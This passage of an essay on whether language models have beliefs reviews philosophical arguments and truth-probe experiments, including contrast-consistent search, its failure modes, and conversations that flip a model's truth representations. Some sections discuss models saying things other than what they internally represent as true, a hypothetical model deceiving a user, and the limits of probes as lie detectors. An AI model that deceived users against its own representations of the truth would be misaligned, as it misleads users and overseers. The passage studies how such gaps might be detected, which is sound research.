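They don't extend this conclusion to every language model. After pre-training, developers usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developers adjust its weights so that its answers earn higher ratings. If the raters reward truthfulness, the model's internal states may acquire the function of being true. The same might happen in a model connected to a camera, if its states respond to what is in front of the camera. Developers could also pre-train a model on text they chose because it was true.

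The last suggestion has the odd consequence that one model might have beliefs that an identical model lacks. Two companies might train identical networks on the same encyclopedia, one because the articles are accurate and the other because they are well written. The models could have exactly the same weights, in which case no test of either model could tell them apart. But only the first company would have trained its model on true text by design, and Hofweber and colleagues explicitly say that it matters whether the text is true by design or by luck.

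They also doubt the other routes, because raters reward only what they believe to be true and a camera shows only how things look. They point out that philosophers have long had the same worry about human perception. *Language Without Propositions* also cites evidence that raters' feedback can increase confident false answers by encouraging a model to answer when it is uncertain.

The argument against pre-trained models may also count against human beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) note in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that humans are partly the product of a process that maximizes genetic fitness, yet we track truth in some domains. If the final objective of a process set the standard for every state it produced, a human belief would be correct when it helped spread its owner's genes. Hofweber and colleagues could answer that evolution kept certain states because they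 were true, and that this makes truth the standard for those states. But training may likewise have kept a network's representation of Burundi because it was accurate and so helped predict the text of atlases. I can't see how to make the exception for people without also making it for some states of pre-trained models.

A state can be supposed to be true without being a belief. A fuel gauge that sticks at "full" is defective, but it has no beliefs. Being supposed to be true is therefore at best a necessary condition for belief. Shanahan also wanted the system to update in light of evidence, and a fine-tuned model could have a state that ought to be true but is false without anything in the model detecting the error.

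### Whether a network contains anything that could be true

In *Language Without Propositions*, Jakub Mácha argues that truth and falsity are properties of propositions, while language models represent meaning at the level of tokens. He thinks this is the main reason models hallucinate, that is, produce fluent but false statements.

He separates two problems. The truth source problem is that neither the training text nor the user is a reliable guide to what is true. The truth representation problem is that the model has no proper place to store a truth if it gets one. Solving one problem would not solve the other. A model trained only on true sentences could still recombine their parts into a false one, and a perfect format for facts would be of little use to a model that was given none.

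Mácha defines a proposition inside a model as a discrete unit that can combine with others and can be true or false. It must have a definite value (true, false or some probability of being true), engineers must be able to find and change it without disturbing the rest, and something must tie it to a checkable state of affairs or to a good stand-in, such as a curated database. His best evidence that current models fall short concerns the second requirement. De Cao and colleagues took a model that answered "Namibia" when asked for the capital of Namibia and edited it to answer "Windhoek". The edit also made the model less likely to answer "Moscow" when asked for the capital of Russia. If the network had stored the two facts separately, correcting one should not have affected the other.

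As a remedy, Mácha proposes reviving logical atomism, the early twentieth-century view of Russell and Wittgenstein that language rests on elementary propositions. Ideally, each elementary proposition would have its own direction in the network's activation space, so that engineers could alter one proposition without affecting another. He presents this as a research programme and doesn't claim to know whether it can work.

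The Namibia result shows that the network does store facts, but in a way that lets them interfere with one another. People's memories interfere too. Someone who has just learned the new neighbour's name may start to fumble the old neighbour's, and no one concludes that she never had a belief about either. Mácha also concedes that present networks do represent elementary propositions, each spread over a vast number of vectors. His remaining objection is to the format of the representation. That format may well explain why models are hard to correct, but it does not establish that a model has nothing inside it that could be true.

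### Indifference to truth

Hicks, Humphries and Slater have argued that chatbots are indifferent to truth in Harry Frankfurt's sense. Frankfurt distinguishes the liar, who pays attention to the truth in order to hide it, from the bullshitter, who cares only about making the right impression. A program whose training rewards plausible continuations looks more like the bullshitter than the liar.

The comparison counts less against models having beliefs than it seems to. A car dealer who says whatever will sell the car may still know which of his cars have rusted through, and his patter is no evidence that he doesn't. Someone can be indifferent to the truth when speaking and still have accurate beliefs. Applied to BOT, the charge of indifference would show that BOT isn't sincerely asserting that Burundi is south of Rwanda, but it would leave open whether some state inside BOT represents that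 it is. Researchers have tried to measure how far models' statements depart from what the models represent as true.

Mácha argues for the stronger conclusion that the notion of truth never enters into how a model writes. The reason he gives is that developers optimize models for prediction, not assertion.

### Truth as a means to prediction

Levinstein and Herrmann reject that step, which they also find in Shanahan. Their investor, who cares only about her returns, illustrates a general feature of decision theory. An agent ranks her options by expected utility. To calculate it for an option, she multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the probability she gives that outcome, then adds up the results. Only the utilities represent what she cares about. But a change in her probabilities can change what she does even when her utilities stay the same, so an explanation of her actions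 shouldn't leave out her beliefs.

A small calculation shows how this might carry over to text. Suppose a network has to predict a quiz book's answer to "Is Burundi south of Rwanda?", and has an internal state equivalent to 90% confidence that the answer is yes. If the book's author gets such questions right 95% of the time, the network should give "yes" a probability of 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.86. If the author answers by tossing a coin, the probability should be 0.5 whatever the internal state, so keeping track of geography doesn't improve the prediction. If the author deliberately gets 95% of the answers wrong, the probability should be 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 0.14. Here the network needs the internal state as much as it did with the accurate author, but uses it to predict a false answer.

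The calculation shows how a system whose only goal is prediction could be sensitive to truth, a possibility Shanahan ruled out, but it doesn't show that any real network is. Levinstein and Herrmann mention evolutionary models in which creatures do better by misperceiving what is at stake in an encounter, and others in which it isn't worth learning from the environment at all.

They acknowledge that a sceptic could still deny that such a state is true or false about the world. They suggest finding out which hidden variables a network uses to predict text, and then deciding whether those variables amount to a model of the world, which is as much a philosophical question as an empirical one.

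In the quiz book example, a network that writes "no" on behalf of the dishonest author has made no mistake by the standard of prediction, even if its internal state represents the answer as yes. Truth is useful to the network for prediction, but its answers don't have to be true to meet that standard. The investor, by contrast, loses money when her beliefs about companies are false, which gives her a reason to revise them. Once the developers have frozen a network's weights, its false answers have no such consequences for it.

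### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

In their later paper, Herrmann and Levinstein describe what researchers would have to find inside a model before it made sense to call it a belief. It would be an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false, or as likely to some degree, and that the model uses when generating text. They propose four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A candidate can meet each one to a greater or lesser extent.

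Accuracy comes first because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. An internal state would pass this test if a probe read it as 0.97 for "Burundi is south of Rwanda" and 0.04 for "Kenya is south of Rwanda", and did about as well on other settled questions of geography. The state would fail if the probe read 0.5 for both sentences while the model still answered geography questions correctly, because something else must be producing the right answers. Researchers can grade such readings with a rule like the Brier score, which penalizes a reading of x by (1 − x)² if the sentence is true and by x² if it is false. A reading of 0.97 for a true sentence gets a penalty of 0.0009, and a reading of 0.5 gets 0.25.

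A philosopher might require beliefs to be reasonable rather than accurate, since a model trained on lies could reasonably hold false beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein think reasonableness is too hard to test, so they require accuracy, but only on easy questions. Similarly, an interpreter of an unknown language would start with sentences about whether it is raining, not about monetary policy. However, on easy questions many other properties coincide with truth, such as being simple to verify online.

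Coherence requires the readings to fit together. If the state reads 0.97 for "Burundi is south of Rwanda", it should read about 0.03 for the denial and about 0.97 for "Rwanda is north of Burundi". It should also give readings for longer sentences built with "and" or "or". A state that read 0.97 for both a sentence and its denial would fail, and the probes in the pair's earlier experiments failed on negation. Passing would not prove belief either. A state that stood for "true and widely believed" could also give readings that add up to 1, because any sentence either is both true and widely believed or is not, and the probabilities of those two cases add up to 1.

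A representation of truth would meet the uniformity criterion if a probe built with sentences about countries also separated true from false sentences about the chemical elements in the same way. If true sentences about elements lay where the false sentences about countries did, the representation would fail, even though a researcher who knew about the reversal could read both. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that the criterion is partly a matter of convenience. They allow that a network that tracked truth with a different method for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, though it would have no single representation of truth. Better tools might one day make such a network readable.

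Without the use requirement, a state could meet the other three requirements and have no effect on anything. In one of their imagined cases, a model is asked whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain, and it recommends the umbrella. Researchers then push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, and it recommends the newspaper. The representation meets the use requirement because changing it changed the recommendation. If the same push changed no recommendations, the model would not be using the representation, even if researchers could read it perfectly. Real cases are harder to judge because a belief's effects depend on what else is going on. A model trying to deceive Alice about Burundi would do better with true beliefs about the country, as an honest model would, but it would tell her different things.

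The four criteria were chosen, according to the paper that proposes them, because they concern truth tracking and the guidance of behaviour. The paper leaves open whether a model's beliefs must also cohere over time, partly because methods for studying this are immature. But Shanahan requires a system to update its beliefs over time, and a state could meet all four criteria at one moment in a system that never revised anything.

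### Quasi-belief

We can talk about what a model "thinks" without first settling whether it has real beliefs. David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, describes the models people talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief that Burundi is south of Rwanda if its behaviour can suitably be interpreted as that of something that believes this. Philosophers called interpretivists hold that this is all there is to belief. Chalmers uses their definition without committing to their theory, so calling something a quasi-belief leaves open whether it is a belief.

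The term "quasi-belief" lets a programmer ask whether a model quasi-believes it is writing for Windows or for Linux, which affects the commands it will write, without debating the nature of belief. The definition leaves open whether a model with quasi-beliefs also has real beliefs. Chalmers attributes quasi-beliefs to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. On that view, Alice's BOT and Bob's BOT could disagree about Burundi while running on the same network.

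Mácha doubts that models are interpretable even to this extent. He is replying to another paper by Chalmers, which draws on Davidson's account of how an interpreter works out what a speaker means and believes. Mácha objects that Chalmers leaves out a condition Davidson insisted on, that an interpreter can assign beliefs to a speaker only by finding most of them true and consistent. He argues that models hallucinate too pervasively to meet this condition. Chalmers had already answered that people get many things wrong too, and that current systems are consistently right on many subjects. Mácha replies that a person's mistakes occur within a set of beliefs that she can use to justify herself, whereas a model produces its true and false statements by the same statistical process. But this reply concerns how the statements are produced, and Davidson's test was whether enough of what a speaker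 holds true is true. A good model easily passes that test on plain matters such as capital cities and the boiling point of water.

Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains instead that the term is too broad. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that turned its users' remarks back into questions, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about them. The difference between ELIZA and a modern model doesn't seem to him a matter of degree, and he thinks philosophers will eventually have to decide which quasi-beliefs are beliefs. Chalmers could reply that ELIZA's few tricks don't support much interpretation, since it gives no stable answer when asked in several ways where Burundi is. A modern model does give a stable answer, but so would a very long list of questions and answers, and behaviour alone may not distinguish the two until someone asks a question that isn't on the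 list.

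## Reading truth and falsehood from a model's activations

A very long list of questions and answers could give the right answer about Burundi without containing anything that distinguishes true sentences from false ones. A language model might contain something that does, and researchers can look for it in the model's activations with a probe. Several probes have worked well, and most of the dispute is about what they found.

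### Building a truth probe

To build a truth probe, researchers take statements labelled true or false, such as "Kenya is south of Rwanda" (false), and record a model's activations at the last word of each statement in one layer. They often choose a late layer because they assume that a network has to process what a statement means before it can represent whether the statement is true. The activations give one labelled point per statement in a space with thousands of dimensions.

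The simplest probe is the difference between two averages:

θ = (mean of the true points) − (mean of the false points)

This θ is the candidate truth direction. To classify a new statement, researchers multiply its activations by θ, entry by entry, and add up the products. The probe classifies the statement as true if this total is higher than the total for the point halfway between the two averages. Suppose activations had only two entries, and the true statements averaged (4, 2) and the false ones (2, 1). Then θ is (4, 2) − (2, 1) = (2, 1), and the total for the halfway point, (3, 1.5), is 2 × 3 + 1 × 1.5 = 7.5. A new statement at (3.5, 1) has a total of 2 × 3.5 + 1 × 1 = 8, so the probe classifies it as true.

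This probe's simplicity is useful because a more complex probe could do much of the sorting into true and false itself, using activations that merely identify the countries and the relation between them. If a single direction separates true from false statements, even on subjects the researchers left out when they built the probe, it is more likely that the network had already sorted them.

### Labelled statements and the trouble with "not"

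Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built an early truth probe in 2023, which Levinstein and Herrmann describe in detail. They wrote or collected 6,084 labelled statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions, and took activations from Facebook's OPT-6.7b. They trained the probe, a small four-layer neural network, on five of the subjects, and it did fairly well when tested on the sixth.

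Levinstein and Herrmann then rebuilt the probe for a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and added a set of statements about capital cities. Its accuracy on the subject left out of training ranged from 69% for chemical elements to 97% for capitals, although the statements about capitals overlapped a good deal with those about cities. But most of the probes did worse than chance on negated versions of the same statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". At the fourth layer from the end, for example, accuracy was 82% on scientific facts and 37% on their negations.

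Adding negated statements to the training data helped only a little. Levinstein and Herrmann trained new probes on all the original statements, including the scientific facts, and on 550 negated statements about companies. These probes classified 53% to 60% of the negated scientific facts correctly. When they trained with the negated scientific facts instead and tested on the negated company statements, the probes classified 57% to 63% correctly.

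They concluded that the original probes had probably found some property that went along with truth in the training statements. One of their suggestions is the property of being true and containing no negation. But a probe that detected exactly this would classify every negated statement as false, and would be right about half the time. A score of 37% suggests a probe that partly ignores the word "not" and responds to whether "earth", "orbit" and "sun" belong together. (A probe that ignored "not" completely would have scored about 18%, because it would be wrong about a negation whenever it was right about the original.)

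Image classifiers fail in a similar way. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, a classifier may learn to tell grass from sand, and then label a cow on a beach as a camel. Photographers can find a cow on a beach, but the statements used for a truth probe are harder to vary, because researchers can only use statements they can label with confidence. These tend to be statements that appear in textbooks, that most people accept and that anyone can check online. Azaria and Mitchell's set included the claim that humans have five senses, which is common in textbooks but not clearly true. When a label like this is wrong, a probe for common opinion would score better than a probe for truth.

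### Consistency in place of labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid using labels so that their method could still work where people don't know the answers. The method, contrast-consistent search, is based on the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values.

They take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" (x+) and once with "No" (x−). One of these texts is true and the other is false, but the method never uses the information about which is which. From the activations of each "Yes" text they subtract the average for all the "Yes" texts, and they do the same for "No", so that the probe can't succeed just by detecting the last word. They then adjust a probe p, whose reading is a number between 0 and 1, to make the following loss as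 small as possible on average:

[p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]² + min(p(x+), p(x−))²

The expression in square brackets is zero when the two readings add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The other term penalizes uncertain readings. Without it, a probe could get a perfect score by giving 0.5 for every statement.

If the probe reads 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.1 for "No", the loss is [0.9 − 0.9]² + 0.1² = 0.01. Two readings of 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, and two readings of 0.9 give 0.8² + 0.9² = 1.45. So the loss is lower for probes that are consistent and decisive. But swapping the readings for "Yes" and "No" in the first example also gives a loss of 0.01, so the method can at best divide answers into two groups, without identifying which group is true. Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy in their tests, and suggested a way to identify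 the true group without labels by using statements joined with "and".

The readings also don't measure how confident the model is. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that training pushes the probe's readings towards 0 and 1, whatever degree of confidence the model might have. For example, readings of 0.6 and 0.4 give a loss of 0.16, while readings of 0.99 and 0.01 give a loss of only 0.0001.

Burns and colleagues tested the method with six models on ten sets of questions, including ones about the sentiment of film reviews, the topics of news articles and common sense. Its average accuracy was 71.2%. The models' own answers, corrected for bias towards particular answers, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on labels reached 83.7%. These averages leave out one model, T0, which had already been trained on most of the questions. The researchers also put wrongly answered questions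 before each new one, to lead the models into answering wrongly too. Most of the models withstood this, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. UnifiedQA's activations apparently still distinguished right answers from wrong ones after its own answers had got worse.

### What else has a low loss

The case for the method assumes that few features other than truth have this consistency. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every two-valued feature of the questions can have it. If a feature h is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question begins with the letter A, a probe can output h for the "Yes" text and 1 − h for the "No" text. For "Are cats mammals?", h is 1, so the outputs are 1 and 0, and the loss is [1 − (1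 − 0)]² + 0² = 0. For "Is Burundi south of Rwanda?", h is 0, so the outputs are 0 and 1, and the loss is [0 − (1 − 1)]² + 0² = 0. The probe achieves the lowest possible loss even though it detects only whether the question begins with A.

The theorem shows that such probes exist, but not that training would produce one. Farquhar and colleagues tested this, mostly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. When the researchers added "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

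In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews and gave her opinion of each review. The researchers had chosen these opinions at random, and the probes predicted them instead of the sentiment of the review. In another experiment, the prompt only implied what Alice would think about texts on companies, and almost half the probes predicted her opinion. With a model trained to follow instructions, the researchers had to repeat Alice's opinion emphatically to get a similarly clear result.

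These results are stronger evidence against the method than against the models. When Farquhar and colleagues plotted Chinchilla's activations, the reviews still fell into positive and negative groups, though less prominently than into "Banana" and "Shed" groups. The activations contained information about sentiment, but the method had found something else. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the texts, but *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) warns that the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge.

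The experiments with Alice also raise the question of whether what a probe finds belongs to the model or to a character in the text, as Alice's opinion does. Farquhar and colleagues expect even better methods of this type to have trouble distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates, which is the difference between the bare model and its persona.

Levinstein and Herrmann found that the method failed even without a planted distraction when they applied it to LLaMA 30b, using plain statements paired with their negations. The probes achieved very low losses, but their accuracy was between 50% and 57%, and 50% is the minimum possible because accuracy is measured using the better of two assignments. The probe had learned to detect the word "not". At the last layer, its readings averaged 0.968 for statements without a negation and 0.035 for statements with one.

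Subtracting the averages should have prevented this. It centres both groups of activations on the same point, so a probe that uses a single direction cannot give high readings to one whole group and low readings to the other. But the probes that produced these figures had an extra layer, which let them use other differences between the groups. That may explain some of the failure, although Levinstein and Herrmann tried various other settings and got no better accuracy.

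### One truth direction, or several

In 2024, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark returned to using labelled statements. They separated true statements from false ones along a single direction, the difference between the model's average activations for each group. This is the most direct evidence for a truth direction. The same year, Lennart Bürger and colleagues published a rival probe that uses one direction for truth and another for whether a statement is affirmative or negated. If the second direction is real, a probe built only from affirmative statements could easily confuse the two directions, which may partly explain the failures on negated statements.

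In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) retested both probes on 16 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters each. They wrote new statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. The true and false statements about cities include 2,750 affirmative and 2,750 negated ones, so a probe that ignored "not" could classify at most half of them correctly.

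Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also added statements about things they had made up, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". No model could have learned whether this is true. A probe with only two labels must classify it as true or false unless researchers add a rule for uncertain cases. They added such a rule to the older probes, but the probes still often classified the made-up statements as true or false with high confidence.

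Their own probe uses three classifiers, one each for "true", "false" and "neither", and combines the results into three probabilities. It also examines every word instead of only the last. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", nothing before "Latvia" can be true or false, so during training only the words from "Latvia" onwards can count as examples of truth. This probe did well on the subject it was trained on and transferred to the other two subjects better than any other probe. The probe based on Marks and Tegmark's averages did moderately well on its own subject and noticeably worse on the other two.

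Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad think models encode a third signal, besides those for truth and falsehood, for statements on which the model has no information either way. They also think truth and falsehood are not opposite ends of one line, because the "true" and "false" directions their probe found are not opposites. They measured how far the two directions spread over separate dimensions, on a scale where 1 would mean a single line and 2 is the maximum, and got 1.93.

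The two conclusions are less independent than they look. The "true" classifier has to separate true statements from both false and made-up ones, and the "false" classifier has to separate false statements from both true and made-up ones. Suppose that true statements lie at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and made-up ones at (0, 1). Truth and falsehood are then exact opposites on the horizontal axis. But the direction from the average of the other two groups to the true statements is (1.5, −0.5), and the corresponding direction for the false statements is (−1.5, −0.5). These are not opposites, because both also point away from the made-up statements. The measured asymmetry could therefore come partly from the made-up statements, and does not by itself show that the network treats truth and falsehood as separate matters.

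The "neither" signal also needs checking, because it might only be a response to odd names such as "Staakess" and carry no information about the truth of the sentence. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say future work should use more natural examples, such as facts that postdate a model's training. A true sentence about a well-known country's new prime minister would contain no strange words. If the probe still classified it as "neither", that would be better evidence of a signal for missing information.

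A probe can also be accurate without showing what the network relies on. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and then predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but the uncle doesn't believe them or invest according to them. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad addressed this worry by steering. They stopped a sentence just before the word that would make it true or false, pushed the activations along a probe's direction, and compared the change in the probability of the correct word with the change for a random word of the same length. On a standardized scale, the difference was 0.44 for their own "true" direction, 0.41 for the direction from Bürger and colleagues' probe, and 0.16 for the direction given by the difference between averages. So the models' outputs depend to some extent on these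 directions, and least on the simplest one.

### All four criteria together

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models against all four of the criteria for belief-like representations that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They placed linear probes on the main stream of activations that runs through the layers and also on single attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. (Hence the title.)

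The large models did well on accuracy, but coherence was only moderate. Steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' later behavior, which meets the use requirement. On uniformity, probes trained on varied data found truth directions that were consistent across subjects. The results were most encouraging for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have propositional attitudes, such as belief, on some standard accounts. One of these is minimal functionalism, on which a state is a belief if it plays enough of a belief's causal role.

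This is the strongest case so far that one set of representations can meet several of the requirements for belief, since earlier studies mostly tested accuracy alone. But the weak result on coherence matters. Although a person can be moderately incoherent about difficult questions and still have beliefs, if a probe gives high readings both to the claim that Burundi is south of Rwanda and to its denial, it is unclear which of the two the model is supposed to believe. The incoherence could lie in the model or in the probe, and a better probe might remove it. The probe was also trained on several subjects at once, which favours a direction that works for all of them, so uniformity was easier to achieve than it would be for a probe trained only on countries and tested on chemical elements.

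### Where the signal comes from

The studies described so far use statements that researchers wrote. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) instead trained probes to detect errors in the models' own answers, then investigated where the probes' information came from. They used four collections of factual questions and 12 models, from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to one with 70 billion.

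For example, a model asked "What is the capital of South Carolina?" answers "Columbia" and adds some remarks about the city. Luo and colleagues blocked the network from drawing on the key words of the question, such as "capital" and "South Carolina", when it processed everything after them. The probe's verdict on the answer changed in some cases, which they call question-anchored, and stayed the same in the others, which they call answer-anchored. Blocking randomly chosen words of the question had much less effect.

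They then took questions that a model had answered correctly and replaced the subject with one from another question, so that "Columbia" might now follow a question about the capital of Ohio. The probe's output changed far more often in the question-anchored cases. When they deleted the question entirely, the output in the answer-anchored cases hardly changed. These results were partly inevitable, because the researchers had sorted the cases by whether the question made a difference. Still, the tests intervene in different ways and their results are consistent.

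The answer-anchored cases count against the idea that the probe reads truth. "Columbia" is right as an answer about South Carolina and wrong as an answer about Ohio, and the word alone is neither. A signal that stays the same when the question changes can't be tracking whether the answer is correct. It may reflect how commonplace the answer is, or how hesitantly the model phrased it. Longer answers sometimes contain claims that are true or false on their own, so the probe may be detecting the truth of those claims, but not whether the answer is correct for the question.

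Question-anchored cases tended to involve well-known people and places, and the models answered them more accurately. Answer-anchored cases were more common for obscure subjects. A probe could therefore depend on something close to truth where a model has the relevant knowledge and on a substitute where it doesn't, and its readings wouldn't show the switch. Luo and colleagues trained a classifier that usually identified the type of case from the activations. They describe this as self-awareness on the model's part, but the classifier's success shows only that the activations differ between the two types.

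They score each probe by the probability, in percent, that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 50. For Llama-3-8B, an ordinary probe scored between 70 and 89 on the four collections. Adjusting how much the network drew on the question raised this to between 79 and 94. Asking the same model whether its answer was true scored between 50 and 56, barely better than guessing.

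### Truth and its rivals

A probe meant to detect truth might instead detect how often people write a sentence, how plausible it sounds or how many people believe it. The simplest version of the frequency explanation is hard to reconcile with recent results. Hardly anyone has written that Riga is not in Estonia, but the statement is true, and the best probes can classify statements of this form correctly.

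A subtler version of this explanation is still possible. A network could represent how strongly "Riga" is associated with "Latvia" in text and reverse the result when the sentence contains "not". This would work for nearly all of Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's statements, since each just relates two things. It might also explain their steering result, because pushing the model towards the usual continuation of a sentence would also favour the correct word. Researchers could test it with cases where the stronger association is the wrong one. For example, Sydney is probably associated with Australia in text more than Canberra is, so a probe for association might classify "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true.

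Common opinion is harder to rule out. Researchers could test the probe on statements that most people get wrong and specialists get right. If its readings matched the specialists' answers, the probe might still be detecting expert opinion rather than truth, and researchers couldn't distinguish the two using labels that came from experts. They could avoid this problem by using sums such as 48,391 + 7,706 = 56,097, which nobody has an opinion about until they work them out and which are unlikely to appear in any training text. If a direction found with statements about cities also separated true sums of this kind from false ones, neither opinion nor frequency would be a good explanation.

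Even a state that stood for common opinion would still track the truth on well-documented subjects, much as Alice's opinion about Burundi does because she got it from an atlas. The evidence that models have states that track the truth in this sense is good for simple statements about familiar things and weak for statements about obscure ones. Shanahan's claim that a network's mechanisms "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth" therefore looks too strong, unless being sensitive to the truth requires more than a correlation learned from the training text.

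Probes provide much less evidence about whether a model has truth as a standard. The experiment with UnifiedQA suggests how a model could track truth without holding its answers to that standard. If Burns and colleagues' probe was reading truth there, the model contained the information it needed to answer correctly but still followed the wrong examples in its prompt. A person who did that might be playing along or might feel uneasy, and we could ask them about it afterwards. With a model, researchers have to look at what it does next, such as whether it takes the answer back, to find out whether anything in it treats the mismatch between its information and its answer as a mistake.

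## How context changes what a model represents as true

Researchers usually build truth probes from statements that stand alone, but a chatbot makes its statements in the middle of a conversation and in the voice of a character. Farquhar and colleagues found probes that predicted what someone named Alice thought of a film review instead of the review's sentiment. A truth direction might therefore record what is true as far as the model can tell, what the character would call true, or what the text so far has presented as true. All three usually match when a helpful assistant answers a simple geography question, so researchers need cases where they differ to find out which one the direction records.

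### Role-play all the way down

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that the model has no view of its own. The conversation keeps adding to the character that the hidden preamble introduced, and the model continues the text as someone of that description might. They use "simulator" for the model together with the loop that picks its tokens, and "simulacra" for the characters it produces. In their account, a character can appear to have beliefs if the model plays it convincingly, but the simulator has none, "not even simulated versions".

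They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who is asked to think of an object chooses one and sticks to it. A chatbot doesn't choose anything, and each of its answers only has to fit the earlier ones. If the player gives up, asks what the object was and then has the program regenerate its reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. Shanahan and colleagues think the chatbot is no more committed to a character than to an object. (They add that a program could easily get round the problem by recording its choice in hidden notes.)

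Shanahan and colleagues apply their role-play account to false statements too. Suppose developers froze a model's weights before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, and the model says that France are the champions. A person who said this might believe it. On their account, the model is playing a knowledgeable person from the standpoint of 2018. But a model that believed what it had learned would also say France, so the example can't distinguish role-play from belief. A test that could would need a character who disagrees with what the model learned in training.

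### A truth direction that flips

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), including Shanahan, created such cases in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, mainly with Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. They wrote yes/no questions with clear answers, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They gave the model each question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No", and recorded its activations as it processed the answer. Then they trained a linear classifier on these activations to separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

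The researchers tested the resulting direction by telling the model that it was opposite day and showing it two questions with reversed answers. On new questions, the direction then scored wrong answers higher than right ones. Perhaps the direction only tracked which answer the assistant was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. The researchers therefore fitted a new direction to questions asked both normally and on opposite day, always labelling the factually correct answer as correct.

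They summarized the results with a margin. They subtracted the classifier's score for the wrong answer to each question from its score for the right one, then added up the differences. If the right answer scores 3 and the wrong one −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores change to −1 and 2, it adds −3, because the wrong answer now scores higher.

Next, they replayed two conversations to Gemma as though it had taken part in them. In one, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a chatbot explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The margin for generic science questions stayed roughly the same throughout, but it fell below zero for questions related to the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective conscious experiences).

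Gemma's answers changed too. Its accuracy on generic questions was 99% without a conversation and 95% after either conversation. On questions about chakras it fell from 77.8% to 0%, and on questions about consciousness from 86.4% to 36.4%. The chakra result is clearer, because philosophers disagree about machine consciousness, so "accuracy" on those questions means agreement with the answers the researchers had chosen. Gemma's accuracy on questions about what it was, such as "Are you a large language model?", also fell, from 90% to 63.3%, after the conversation in which it had supposedly called itself a god.

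A conversation about consciousness with Gemma itself had a similar effect, so the flip didn't depend on replaying someone else's words. The researchers also used a scripted argument between two copies of a language model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. After a few turns, the representations flipped back and forth as the speaker changed. The weights stayed the same throughout, so the model's stored knowledge can't have changed with each turn. Lampinen and colleagues think this fits role-play better than a change of belief. The result also complicates Chalmers's proposal that quasi-beliefs belong to an entity tied to a particular conversation, because this single conversation would have needed a separate believer for each side.

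Stories had much less effect. After Gemma had supposedly written a science-fiction story about a civilization inside the sun, its representations of related questions hardly changed. A story about a conscious language model named Gemma changed them somewhat more, but still much less than the conversations did. So the effect depends on the context in which a claim appears as well as on the claim itself.

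The researchers also tried to undo the flip by extending the chakra conversation with an exchange in which the user reveals that it was an evaluation and the model criticizes its earlier answers. The margin for the chakra questions rose substantially, but not enough for the classifier to favour the right answers again.

These results count against using a fixed probe as a lie detector. The label-free method of Burns and colleagues was even less reliable, often misjudging generic questions after a long conversation. Steering was also unreliable. Steering that made Gemma say "yes" more often without a conversation made it say "no" more often after the chakra conversation, although it worked as expected after the one about consciousness. However, the main experiments covered few conversations, and they used activations from after the answer was already in place, so they don't show that the flipped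 representations caused Gemma's answers.

### Playing a historical figure

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) got a very different result in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras. For each character, they collected false statements the character would have accepted and false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. One of the statements Darwin would have accepted was that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. They scaled their truth probes' readings so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

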